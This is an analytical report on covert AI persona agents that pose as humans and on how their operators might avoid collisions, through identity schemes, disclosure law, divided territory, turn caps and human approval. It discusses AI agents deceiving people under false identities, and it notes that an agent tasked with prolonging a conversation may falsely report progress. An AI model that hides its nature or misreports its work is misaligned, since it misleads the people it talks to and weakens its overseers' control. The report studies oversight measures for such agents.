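| Agent Identity Document | The output came from the declared model and tools | Who operates the agent, and what the operator held back | 1.2–1.8 times the usual response time at first, 1.9–7.9 times by the 32nd message |
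| Delegated authority | A particular user authorised a particular agent | Revocation, and chains of agents across organisations | None reported |

An agent could pass all of these checks and still lie. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so verifying an agent's identity cannot guarantee how it will behave.

Only 21.9% of organisations gave their agents separate identities in 2026, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cited in April. Another 45.6% ran agents on shared keys, which cannot show which agent acted. Microsoft, Okta and other companies sell identity products for agents, but South found that these worked together only to a limited extent. In October, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that no existing framework could do all three of the following: distinguish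 people from agents, tie an identity to the model actually running, and hold a human responsible. They had a reason to stress the gap because they were proposing their own framework, but their conclusion fits the April figures.

### Keeping the ID from the other party

A voluntary ID scheme wouldn't reveal a persona agent, because the agent claims to be a person and nobody expects a person to have an agent ID. A compulsory scheme would reveal it if the platform made people prove that they were people. Ramil and colleagues' framework classes every participant as human or agent, so a persona agent would have to register as an agent or falsely register as a human.

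Chan and colleagues emphasise that an agent can be linked to its operator without showing that link to everyone. For example, the link could be visible only to the platform. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth already works roughly this way. The agent's software signs its requests to a website, so the website can recognise the company running the agent, but other visitors cannot. The standard is meant to let well-behaved agents past defences against bots. South reported in 2025 that the internet companies Cloudflare and Vercel were supporting it.

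If a platform also knew the operator behind each agent, it could detect when two personas started talking and alert both operators. Neither operator would have to join a registry or know that the other existed, so this would work even between strangers, such as when one operator's invented publicist pitches to another's invented reporter.

The platform could not see the conversation if it moved elsewhere, and many romance scammers suggest moving to WhatsApp. A dishonest employee could also expose every persona on the platform. And operators would have to trust a company whose own rules may prohibit fake accounts.

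Another option is a sealed ID, which hides the operator's name until a court or registrar opens it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity, much as internet providers hold customers' names and can give them to investigators. For AI agents, this remains a proposal. The registrar and a court could each hold part of the key, so neither could open an ID alone.

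If AI agents had sealed IDs and people didn't, showing one would reveal that an AI was behind the persona. The platform would have to keep the ID hidden, or people would need sealed IDs too. A sealed ID also helps mainly after the harm is done. If a scambaiter invented bank details that turned out to belong to a real customer, the customer could ask a court to find out who was responsible, but the sealed ID would not have prevented the mistake.

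An operator could also prove that someone accountable exists without saying who. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs let the holder of a credential prove one fact and reveal nothing else. An operator running a persona would have to choose that fact carefully. "A person is responsible for this account" would be true of a police persona with a supervisor, and would not expose it if ordinary users proved the same thing. "A person is responsible for this agent" would also be true but would reveal that the persona is an AI agent, and "A person is writing these messages" would be false.

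If each person could get only one such credential, and could use it for only one account per platform, the scheme would also limit the number of personas. Pinal County would need 50 willing employees to run its 50 personas. The limit would be less effective against organised crime, because the scam division in Myanmar could collect credentials from its roughly 300 workers, with or without their consent.

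No police force or platform is publicly known to use any of these arrangements for persona agents.

### What disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest disclosure rule. Article 50, as published on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. People must receive the information no later than the first interaction. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026.

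In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) goes further and says that AI agents should disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. The article mentions only the first, so a court might not enforce the second. The Commission approved the text in July, but according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

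The duty protects people, and the guidelines exclude background exchanges between AI systems whose output is not intended to reach a person. Two persona agents on a dating app would probably not be excluded, since their developers built both to talk to people. If a provider cannot tell in advance whom an agent will meet, the agent should disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. An agent that followed this rule would also tell any persona agent it met that it is an AI.

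The guidelines do not require disclosure when a person properly reviews the AI's messages and sends them as the main party to the conversation. A scam worker who pastes in replies from ChatGPT would therefore not have to disclose the AI's use. The possibility of human review isn't enough for this exemption. The email scambaiting system, whose reviewers sent most of its messages unchanged, would be a borderline case.

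Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, pictures and sound in a way that software can detect. According to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Such a mark could expose a persona whose operator used a commercial image generator for its profile picture, even if the persona never admitted to being AI.

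American rules are narrower. California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence their vote. Most police personas have neither purpose, and the PR agency's invented publicists sought press coverage, which does not clearly count as a sale. California's newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human. It regulates companies that offer these chatbots, so it does not clearly cover a persona that contacts strangers under a false name. Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity in the United States as of April. They also list China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, which date from September 2025.

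### Collisions between exempt agencies

Article 50 does not apply to AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, with appropriate safeguards for other people's rights. The exception does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes. Similar exceptions apply to the rules on marking AI-generated content and labelling deepfakes.

*concerning law enforcement exemptions in the draft AI act transparency guidelines*, by ava, quotes draft guidelines from May 2026 that gave an "AI-undercover agent" as an example of a system exempt from the AI Act's transparency rules. The guidelines extended the exemption beyond police to private organisations, such as security companies and banks, if the law authorises what they do. The Act also excludes systems that serve only scientific research. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Act does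 not affect member states' powers over national security, so it would probably not cover the fake accounts of Germany's intelligence offices.

Under these exemptions, each agency may hide its agents but does not learn who else is hiding theirs. Suppose that 1,000 AI agents on a platform pose as people, of which 900 work for businesses, 60 for police forces and 40 for criminals. If the businesses obey the disclosure law and the others don't disclose anything, 100 covert agents remain. For any police agent, the share of the other covert agents that also belong to police rises from about 6% to about 60%. The number of meetings between police agents stays the same, but they make up a much larger share of the remaining meetings between covert agents.

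Criminals could do the same calculation. Before the law, an account that seemed to be an AI posing as a person would most likely have belonged to a business, but afterwards it would more likely belong to the police. A disclosure law could therefore make undercover police accounts easier to detect without stopping police forces from interfering with each other.

The exception depends on legal authorisation and safeguards, so governments could use it to address part of this problem. A member state could require operators to enter covert agents in a registry, or give a registrar a sealed ID, before it authorises them. That rule would cover police and banks within one country, but not intelligence offices, foreign agencies or criminals.

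### What platforms allow

A platform can forbid false identities even where the law exempts them. Facebook requires people to use the name they go by in everyday life, and it does not exempt police. The company told this to the Memphis police in 2018, after they had used a fake account to watch activists, and to the Los Angeles police in 2021. In 2023 Facebook's parent company, Meta, sued the surveillance company Voyager Labs, accusing it of using more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data on users. On some other services, such as Reddit, using an invented name does not by itself break the rules.

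A platform can delete fake accounts, as Facebook did with the French and Russian networks in the Central African Republic, but an investigation isn't illegal just because it breaks the platform's rules. Police therefore have a reason to keep using fake accounts and to hide them from the platform, so a platform-only ID couldn't provide the alerts it otherwise could. The platform could exempt police accounts that registered with it, but it would then knowingly help deceive its own users, possibly including some in countries where those police have no authority.

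### Whether to permit covert personas

In a post on a personal blog, a writer known only as ava argues that the draft guidelines should limit the law-enforcement exception to specific cases. Police have long used informants and undercover officers, but ava argues that persuasive software makes deception easier and allows far more of it. Many of the people deceived will be innocent, and their friends and families will be affected too. Defendants may struggle to discover that an AI wrote the messages used against them, or that it pressured them. The draft did not require a judge to approve each use, and ava thinks "preventing crime" is vague enough to justify too much. This is one person's view, but the concern about defendants is hard to dismiss because the same exception removes the marks that would let them identify AI-generated evidence.

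Even ava accepts that disclosure would ruin some investigations, such as those into child exploitation and terrorism. Fraud is another clear case, since the email scambaiting system would have obtained few mule accounts if each message had begun with a notice that an AI wrote it. The system's results support using false identities for particular tasks. The Overwatch catalogue also includes a persona that recruits protesters, which those results do not justify and which has no comparable record of success.

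Requiring a warrant would be a compromise. American police often don't need one to deceive someone online. In 2022 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a video he had shared on Snapchat with an undercover officer, whom he had accepted as a friend without knowing his identity. That reasoning is less convincing when software runs the account, because officers' working hours no longer limit how many people the police can befriend.

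A separate warrant for every contact would be impractical when a persona waits for strangers to message it. A judge could instead approve an operation's purpose, its number of personas and its end date. If one court handled all the warrant applications in a region, it could also identify overlapping operations from its files.

A complete ban on police personas would end collisions between police agents, but criminals would ignore it. The model of Satyam and colleagues suggests that if the ban extended to scambaiting, scammers would spend less time on invented victims and reach more real ones.

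A different objection is that coordination makes a harmful practice run better. Collisions waste money and sometimes expose operations the public would not otherwise hear about, as the fight in Detroit did. Without collisions to worry about, an agency could run more personas with less risk of embarrassment.

This is a good reason to attach conditions to coordination, but not to leave collisions alone. Collisions also harm bystanders, like the local journalists in the Central African Republic whom Russian accounts accused of being fake. And they are an unreliable form of oversight, because operators may never notice them or may keep them quiet. A registry could serve the public better if the agencies using it had to publish how many personas they ran, as Berlin's intelligence office has done, and for what purposes.

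Reducing the number of personas would reduce collisions without any coordination. In the earlier example of four operators with 50 personas each, halving every operator's personas would cut contacts between different operators from about 150 to about 38. If two of the operators stopped running personas instead, contacts would fall to 25, even though 100 personas would remain in both cases. Limiting who may run personas may therefore prevent more collisions than asking every operator to run fewer.

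## Dividing the ground and limiting conduct

Operators that won't identify their personas to anyone can still avoid each other by agreeing to work in different places. Navies have long divided the sea this way, even though their submarines depend on staying hidden. An operator that won't agree to anything can still limit what its own agent does.

### Patrol areas for submarines

Allied navies tell each other enough about their submarines' movements to keep them apart. According to a Canadian vice-admiral's testimony on openparliament.ca, the allies share which submarines are present and what routes they will take, and they separate any that would operate in the same area. A crew can then be confident that no other friendly submarine is in its assigned space. A submarine crossing an ocean may be assigned a "moving haven", a zone that travels along its planned route.

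In other testimony on openparliament.ca, a Canadian commander said the authorities that assign these areas are like a referee. An international body acts as a clearing house, and countries take part voluntarily. The commander said the system had worked very well for at least three or four decades. Each crew needs to know the limits of its own area but not where the other submarines are.

The system did not protect two submarines that were especially hard to find. On the night of 3–4 February 2009, the British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, both built to carry nuclear missiles, collided deep in the Atlantic. They were moving very slowly and nobody was hurt, but both returned damaged. According to AFP's *Nuclear subs didn't know they'd hit each other* (2009), the French commander surfaced and reported that he had probably hit a container. The French defence minister, Hervé Morin,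 said the British did not mention their own problem until France reported the incident. British staff then inspected the French submarine and concluded that the two had collided.

Accounts differ on how far France had earlier coordinated its submarine patrols with its allies. French naval officials told AFP that France coordinated the patrol zones of its attack submarines, but never those of its missile submarines. Milmo (2009), in *So, Admiral, what have you got to say about the nuclear submarine*, reported that France was understood to have taken part in the allies' exchange of submarine locations. The officials' version is more convincing, and Ploughshares' *Secrecy may have caused nuclear-sub collision* supports it, citing NATO sources who said that France, Britain and the United States all withheld the locations of their missile submarines.

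Hydro International's *The Prevention of Mutual Interference Within the Subsea Littoral* attributes the collision partly to France's absence from NATO's system for separating submarines. But a NATO spokesman told AFP that the alliance had no role in managing the movements of any member's missile submarines, so joining would probably not have helped. In 1984, a French admiral had proposed sharing information on these patrols to avoid an accident, according to his British counterpart at the time. The two countries did not reach an agreement.

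The British defence secretary, John Hutton, told Parliament that his department's earlier estimate of the risk of a collision was "extremely low", according to the Acronym Institute's *Proliferation in Parliament* (2009). But Milmo notes that missile submarines tend to gather in the same deep, quiet "nesting grounds". The estimate would be reasonable if they spread out evenly across the ocean instead. If two submarines each pick one of 1,000 areas at random, the chance that they pick the same one is 0.1%, but it rises to 10% if only ten areas are suitable. Persona agents gather in the same chat groups for similar reasons.

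Morin's suggestion after the collision was "to think about the patrol zones", as SHINE's *Collision of silent subs to get countries talking* reported. Stephen Saunders, the editor of the reference book *Jane's Fighting Ships*, thought the two navies could have kept to different parts of the ocean without endangering their secrecy. The objection is that an enemy who learned of the division would have less water to search for each submarine. Morin later denied that submarine patrols were under discussion with Britain, according to Bruxelles2's *What are the French and British really discussing?*

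Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to cooperate more closely on their nuclear arsenals (CNA, *British jets join French nuclear exercise for first time, France says*, 2026). Officials met again in London this November (Cabinet Office, *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration*, 2026). It is unclear whether the two countries now divide their patrol areas.

Police forces could easily make the same exception for their most sensitive personas. Other operators are least likely to recognise those personas because they have the best cover, so exempting them would remove the separation where it is most useful.

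### Reserving airspace before a flight

Drone operators have less to hide, so they can compare their plans in more detail. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance*, a NASA report, describes a system in which operators share each planned flight as a four-dimensional volume: a block of airspace and the period when the drone will be in it. Two flights conflict only if their volumes overlap in all four dimensions.

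Suppose one operator has reserved the air between 50 and 100 metres above a park from 10:00 to 10:15. A second operator wants to cross the park at 80 metres at 10:10. It can wait until 10:20, fly at 120 metres or go around the park. It can also ask to share the space, since NASA's design lets operators negotiate some overlaps without changing their routes.

Each operator files its plans through a company called a service supplier, and a standard published by the standards organisation ASTM (2022) covers how suppliers work together. A shared discovery service records which supplier has a plan in which area. A supplier with a new plan uses this service to find other suppliers with plans nearby, then gets the details from them directly. Before the service accepts the new plan, the supplier must show that it has the latest version of every overlapping plan. This stops two operators from unknowingly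 reserving the same space at the same time.

Some conflicts need a rule about who gives way. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management* lists priority, negotiation and fairness among the topics for an update. Without such rules, an operator could shut out its competitors by reserving airspace early and repeatedly.

The standard's safety case covers only deconfliction before flight. If wind blows a drone out of its reserved volume, the drone needs some other protection, and so does a persona agent whose target moves to another app.

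### Dividing platforms and cases

Police forces could reserve a combination of platform, region, type of crime and period. One county might take child exploitation cases on a dating app in September while another takes drug sales on the same app. As with drones, two reservations would conflict only if they overlapped in all four. The list of reservations would contain no personas or suspects, so anyone who stole it would learn less than from a registry. It would still reveal which platforms the police were watching, and that could endanger personas on the smaller platforms.

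Even an imperfect division could greatly reduce contact between different operators' personas. In the earlier example, four operators, each with 50 personas, made a total of about 150 such contacts on a platform of 10,000 accounts. Suppose each operator instead gets a quarter of the platform, keeps its personas there and makes 90% of its contacts there. Each persona then makes five contacts elsewhere, where 2% of the accounts it can reach are other operators' personas, so the total falls to about 20. These figures are illustrative and assume that people stay in the quarter where they started.

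Targets move between platforms. Romance scammers often ask a victim to leave the platform where they met, and a trafficker may advertise on one site and recruit on another. If a target crosses into another operator's area, the first operator can't simply hand over the conversation, because the target trusts a particular persona. Operators could adapt the moving haven used for submarines and let the first operator follow the target for a fixed time, provided that it notifies whoever holds the new area.

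Case types are also hard to separate. A romance scam may involve forced labour, money laundering and stolen photographs, and three agencies could each claim it. Giving the whole case to one agency prevents interference but leaves the victims dependent on that agency's staff and priorities. Reservations should therefore lapse if the operator doesn't use them.

Scammers will ignore any division that police agree on, and if they learn of it, they can move to platforms that no operator has taken. Private scambaiters and groups that hunt sex offenders may ignore it too. Division works best for a few operators with steady, local work, and it offers little protection from a persona whose operator never joined.

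### Checking before making contact

Before acting, an operator can look for signs of another operation without asking anyone. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did this when it broke into computers abroad. A group called the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's stolen files in 2017, and researchers at the CrySyS Lab in Budapest spent a year studying part of them. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) describes what they found.

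The files included scripts that checked a machine for traces of other countries' hackers. In 2013 the scripts covered at least 45 operations, and the NSA generally needed only two to five signs to recognise each one. If a script found something of particular interest, it could show NSA staff an instruction such as "UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK". Other instructions told staff to get help quickly, including when the script had found a friendly tool.

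The agency worried that other hackers might steal its tools, watch it work or carelessly draw attention to the machine. It also wanted to see what those hackers were taking. Tools belonging to close allies such as Britain were probably on the list so that the allies could keep out of each other's way, according to The Intercept.

Staff could act on a label and an instruction without knowing whose tools they had found. The list used labels such as "Sig8", which the CrySyS researchers matched to Stuxnet, a secret program that had sabotaged Iran's nuclear work. Few people in the government knew about Stuxnet, so naming it in the instructions could have exposed the operation.

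A persona agent's software could run a similar check before the first message. It would compare the other account with signs of known covert operations, such as a profile picture that another persona has used, and return only "continue", "stop" or "ask a supervisor". Neither the agent nor the officer running it would then have any secret about the other operation to give away.

This check requires no cooperation, but somebody has to compile the list. The NSA could draw on a specialist team and years of intelligence, but a county sheriff has neither. The check also misses any operation that nobody has identified yet, so a clean result is weak evidence that no other operation is present. Such a list is also worth stealing. Once the NSA's list leaked, outsiders could work out which foreign operations the agency knew about.

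Checking matters most around valuable targets. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky found tools from six hacking groups on one machine at a research institute in the Middle East. A well-connected trafficker could similarly attract many personas.

Withdrawing from a conversation can be risky. A scambaiter that leaves a suspicious conversation loses very little. But a police persona might be talking to a child who seems to be in danger, and leave because the child's account resembles another force's persona. If the child is real, the mistake could be serious. In such cases the software should pause the agent and hand the conversation to a person.

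### Loops between automatic programs

Two agents may still meet after all these precautions, and each then has to rely on its own limits. Simple programs show what can happen without any. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price the same textbook about flies. One seller's program charged 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round multiplied both prices by

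0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The price passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. Starting from $100, it would take 52 rounds to reach that level. A rule requiring a person to approve any price above $1,000 would have stopped the rise in the tenth round.

Email programs had a similar problem when one automatic holiday reply triggered another. A 2004 internet standard tells programs to label automatic replies and not to answer messages that carry the label. It also recommends waiting several days before sending the same reply to the same person again. A persona agent can't use the label without revealing that it is automated, but it can limit its own replies, which works even if the other program follows no rules.

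There is less evidence about language models in everyday use. In December 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which one Claude agent ran small shops in the company's offices and another acted as chief executive. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". This shows that two capable agents may keep talking long after they have run out of business to discuss, although it was not a collision, since both belonged to one operator and neither was hiding its identity. Structured replies like those that reduced echoing wouldn't necessarily help, because two agents can keep talking indefinitely while staying in role.

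No published study appears to compare deployed persona agents with and without a turn limit, so the case for limits rests on evidence from simpler programs and on arithmetic.

### Caps on turns and spending

Suppose an operator's agents hold 1,000 conversations, 100 of them with other operators' personas. If each of those 100 would run for 200 turns, the agents would spend 20,000 turns talking to no real person. Limiting every conversation to 25 turns would reduce that to 2,500. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative.

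The cap also applies to the 900 conversations with real people. Suppose that 180 of these need more than 25 turns, and 45 of those need more than 100. Instead of ending long conversations automatically, the operator could have a person review them at 25 turns. The table assumes that the reviewer recognises 80 of the 100 personas and wrongly stops nine of the 180 genuine cases:

| Rule | Turns spent on other personas | Genuine conversations cut short |
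|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20,000 | 0 |
| End at 100 turns | 10,000 | 45 |
| End at 25 turns | 2,500 | 180 |
| Review at 25 turns | 6,000 | 9 |

Ending every conversation at 25 turns saves 17,500 turns but cuts short 180 genuine cases, or about 97 turns saved for each case lost. Model-written turns cost so little that few operators would accept this trade if computing costs were their only concern. The stronger reasons for a limit are that long conversations take up staff time and can produce false evidence.

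Review does better than the 100-turn cap on both counts, but reviewing the 280 conversations that pass 25 turns would take about 23 hours at five minutes each. The results also depend on the reviewer's skill, and people are generally bad at spotting an AI that has a persona. If the reviewer recognised only 40 of the 100 personas, the wasted turns would rise to 13,000. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence outside the conversation, such as whether a phone number or bank account exists.

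Conversation length is also a useful clue. In this example, personas make up 10% of all conversations, but 36% of those that pass 25 turns and 69% of those that pass 100. An operator with little staff time could start with the longest conversations.

No single turn cap suits every operation. Scammers in the email deployment who disclosed an account did so after about ten turns on average, while CHATTERBOX usually had to exchange 70 or more messages first. A 25-turn cap might suit the email system but would end most CHATTERBOX conversations too early. Each operator should set its cap from its own successful cases, allowing for slower ones that an existing cap would have cut off before they succeeded.

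Caps have an important advantage over registries because only one of the two operators in an encounter needs to adopt a cap, whereas a registry needs both to take part. If half of all operators adopt caps and encounters are random, at least one side has a cap in 75% of encounters, while a registry with the same uptake would cover 25%. At 90% adoption, a cap applies in 99% of encounters.

The software should add together all turns with the same contact, including any that continue on another app. Otherwise ten personas from one police force could each spend 25 turns on the same account. It should also vary the cap, perhaps between 15 and 35 turns, because a scammer could learn to recognise accounts that always left after 25.

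The operator needs separate limits on spending, both per conversation and in total. Two police personas, one posing as a drug buyer and the other as a seller, could agree on a price within a few messages. A limit of $50 per conversation would contain the loss from that deal but would still allow $50,000 in spending across 1,000 conversations. Computing costs also need a total limit, because an adversary can open thousands of short conversations to use up a budget.

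### Stopping when nothing new turns up

A cap on turns ends productive conversations as well as empty ones. An operator could instead stop an agent, or call in a reviewer, after a set number of turns without new information. Two scambaiting agents that keep asking each other where to send money would soon reach that limit.

The rule depends on what counts as new. New details in a story should not count, because language models can invent relatives, jobs and illnesses for as long as anyone asks. A bank account should count only after the bank confirms that it exists, and a meeting place only if there is other evidence that the person intends to go there. Without these checks, two personas could satisfy the rule by lying to each other.

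Real conversations also have quiet periods. A romance scammer may spend a week building trust before mentioning money, and a frightened victim may take longer to say anything useful. The limit has to be looser for these cases, perhaps 40 turns instead of ten, with the turn cap as a backstop. A police operation could also count progress towards making someone safe, which matters more than obtaining another account number.

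The operator should write the rule into ordinary software, because an agent whose task is to keep a scammer talking has a reason to describe each exchange as progress, so its report is poor evidence that it should continue.

### Decisions that need a person

Payments, public accusations and arrests can do harm that ending the conversation can't undo. A person should approve any of these in advance, after checking whether the other party exists outside the conversation. The Russian accounts in the Central African Republic accused real journalists of being fake, and an automated persona could make the same mistake many times a day.

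An arrest usually involves the police meeting someone in person. The meeting proves that the person is real but not that they are a suspect, since they could be another force's undercover officer. The supervisor should therefore enter the meeting in an event deconfliction registry before approving it, even if the conversation was never entered in any registry.

Approval protects people only if the approver can refuse. A supervisor who gets 200 requests a day will probably accept most of them after a glance. An agent's summary can also make a weak case look strong by leaving out that the persona was the first to raise the idea of a crime. The approver should read the original messages and get few enough requests to have time to do so. It would also help if the approver got no credit for arrests.

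The same person should decide whether to put more resources into a case. Requiring one piece of outside evidence before a detective joins would interrupt a spiral of mutual deception, whatever the two agents had told each other.

Each operator also needs a named contact for incidents. A police force can publish a telephone number, without listing any of its accounts, for people who suspect that one of them has deceived them or interfered with their work. The contact should take down the details and promise to look into them, but should not confirm during the call that an account belongs to the force, since the caller may be a criminal trying to find out. If the caller claims to represent another agency, the contact can check this by calling back through that agency's switchboard.

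Such a contact can't prevent the first encounter, but it can stop both sides from continuing to misread it, as France's report to the British did in 2009.
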